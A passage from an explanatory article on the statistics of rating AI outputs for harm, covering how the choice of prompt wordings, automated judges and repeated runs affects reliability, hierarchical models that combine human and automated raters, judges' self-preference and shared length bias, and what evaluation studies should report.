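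Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A full design with five wordings, three judges and eight repeated runs cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only a further 5%. On Chatbot Arena, averaging over judges and wordings also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each answer from 1 to 5. When they chose directly between the two answers, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

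A noisy score also rewards developers who try many versions and publish the best. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the error multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where K is the number of versions. Meta reportedly tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and for K = 27 the expected maximum is about 2. The paper projects that a developer trying 27 versions would gain 41 points on the site's rating scale with a single automated judge and one wording, but 7 points if scores were averaged over three judges and five wordings. A safety team that tests many candidate models and releases the one with the lowest harm score faces the same distortion, and should collect fresh ratings for the model it selects.

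### Prompts, models and runs in the tutorial

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through a planning exercise in which every rating is simulated, including those from the three human raters. Three language models score 120 responses, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. If the aim is to rank responses, the error variance for one response is:

σ²(wording)/W + σ²(judge)/J + σ²(wording and judge)/(WJ) + σ²(run)/(WJT)

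Each variance here is that of an interaction with the response, because a judge who is equally harsh on everything does not change the ranking. W, J and T are the numbers of wordings, judges and runs. An absolute score also requires adding the variance in overall severity across wordings and across judges.

| Wordings × judges × runs | Calls per response | Reliability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
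| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 |

Repeated runs of one configuration agreed with each other at .93, but this figure is not the reliability of the scores. Using five runs improved reliability by only .04, because a judge that misreads a response usually misreads it again.

The tutorial recommends spreading calls across both judges and wordings. But its variance estimates imply that four judges with one wording would reach .89, slightly better than two judges with two wordings. The judges matter most in this example, and whether that holds elsewhere depends on variances that are hard to estimate precisely. The estimated variance in severity between the three judges was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

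### Automated judges as additional raters

A team with both kinds of rating can put them into one model. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a way to do this at the UK AI Security Institute, using simulated scores from 1 to 10. In their hierarchical version, each person or automated judge has its own severity, but the severities come from two distributions. In the notation for harm:

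r_j ~ Normal(ν_human, σ_human²) if rater j is a person

r_j ~ Normal(ν_auto, σ_auto²) if rater j is an automated judge

The difference ν_auto − ν_human is how much harsher automated judges are than people on average. The two variances measure how much raters differ within each group. Giving both groups one common distribution would shrink them toward a shared average, and a few automated judges with thousands of ratings each could then determine the estimate of typical human severity. The model can combine the two kinds of ratings only if people and judges have scored some of the same outputs, or random samples from the same set.

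Repeated runs of a judge belong under one rater label because they all come from the same rater. A judge that gives almost the same answer every time has a much smaller residual variance than a person, so an ordered or yes/no model with one residual scale for both will misstate how strongly each one's ratings depend on harm.

Dubois and colleagues add two interactions that matter for comparing AI models. A grader-by-item term shows whether a judge is unusually harsh on particular questions. A grader-by-model term can reveal *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour outputs from its own model family. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists self-preference among the known biases of automated judges.

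The interaction does not show which judge is biased. Suppose judge A, built on AI model A, rates model A's outputs 0.5 points less harmful than model B's, while judge B, built on model B, rates model B's outputs 0.3 points less harmful than model A's. If both judges are equally biased toward their own family, each bias is 0.4 points and model A is truly 0.1 points safer. If only judge A is biased, its bias is 0.8 points and model B is truly 0.3 points safer. The scores fit both explanations equally well, so the team needs human ratings of both models' outputs, or a judge from an unrelated family, to decide between them.

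Researchers can also use the framework to explain a poor agreement coefficient. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. When the researchers removed each grader's estimated severity and simulated the scores again, alpha rose substantially, which showed that most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in severity. The models are available in HiBayES, the software package that accompanies Luettgau and colleagues' framework. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per task, where partial pooling estimates each task partly from data on related tasks. Partial pooling does not make up for having too few raters, though. With three graders of each kind, the prior largely determines the estimates of both severity variances.

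### Errors that judges share

The formulas above divide the judges' variance by the number of judges, which assumes that their errors are independent. Language models learn from overlapping data and may make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then J judges are worth only:

effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

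An analysis of judges alone can't detect error that the judges share. Suppose the true harm of outputs has a variance of 0.8, and the judges share an error that varies across outputs with a variance of 0.4. The covariance between any two judges' ratings is then 1.2, so the model's estimate of output variance includes the shared error, which inflates the reliability. If people who don't share this error rate the same outputs on the same latent scale, the covariance between a person and a judge is only 0.8, and the difference of 0.4 is the variance of the shared error.

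The simulated ratings in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* contain a bias of this kind. For each standard deviation of response length, the scores from all three language models rise by 0.23 points more than those from the simulated human raters. The averaged automated scores still correlated at .88 with the human average, had almost the same mean, and passed every conventional test of agreement. The variance between responses was 1.09 in the automated scores and 0.87 in the human ones, partly because the automated scores also measured length. The bias appeared only in a regression of the difference between automated and human scores on length.

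A bias shared by all judges doesn't distort a comparison if it affects both AI models equally. But if one AI model writes longer refusals and every judge treats length as a sign of harm, the estimated difference between the models will include that bias, and adding judges will make the wrong estimate look more certain. Teams should therefore compare the judges' ratings with human ratings separately for each AI model, because overall agreement can be high even when the judges are too lenient on one model and too strict on another.

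### What a study should report

Readers need enough detail to work out which errors cancelled and which remained. The table combines recommendations for human and automated ratings.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target | The population of raters and prompts that the result should cover, and which effects the analysis treats as fixed |
| Design | Numbers of raters, prompts and outputs; ratings per output and per rater; who judged which AI model, how the team assigned them, and how many outputs link the panels |
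| Rating task | Full instructions, scale and any cutoff for "harmful"; rules for excluding raters |
| Variances | Every component with an interval, including rater-by-model, and the link function |
| Comparison | The difference between AI models with its own interval, and the average rates in percent |
| Automated judges | Exact versions and dates, all wordings, temperature, number of runs, unusable answers, and agreement with people for each AI model |

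A study that compares a harm rate with a safety threshold should also give the probability that the true rate is on the opposite side of the threshold from the estimate. Luettgau and colleagues ask whether anyone would consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky when the threshold is 25%. If five raters judge 100 outputs and the estimated rate is 10%, the variances used here imply roughly a 30% chance that the rate across all such raters is below 8%.

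Card and colleagues recommend publishing anonymized raw ratings along with the analysis code. For harm ratings, the file needs one row per rating, with identifiers for the rater, prompt, output and AI model. If the outputs are too dangerous to release, the team can withhold the text and still publish the identifiers and scores. Other researchers can use these to estimate every variance in the formulas above that the design identifies.
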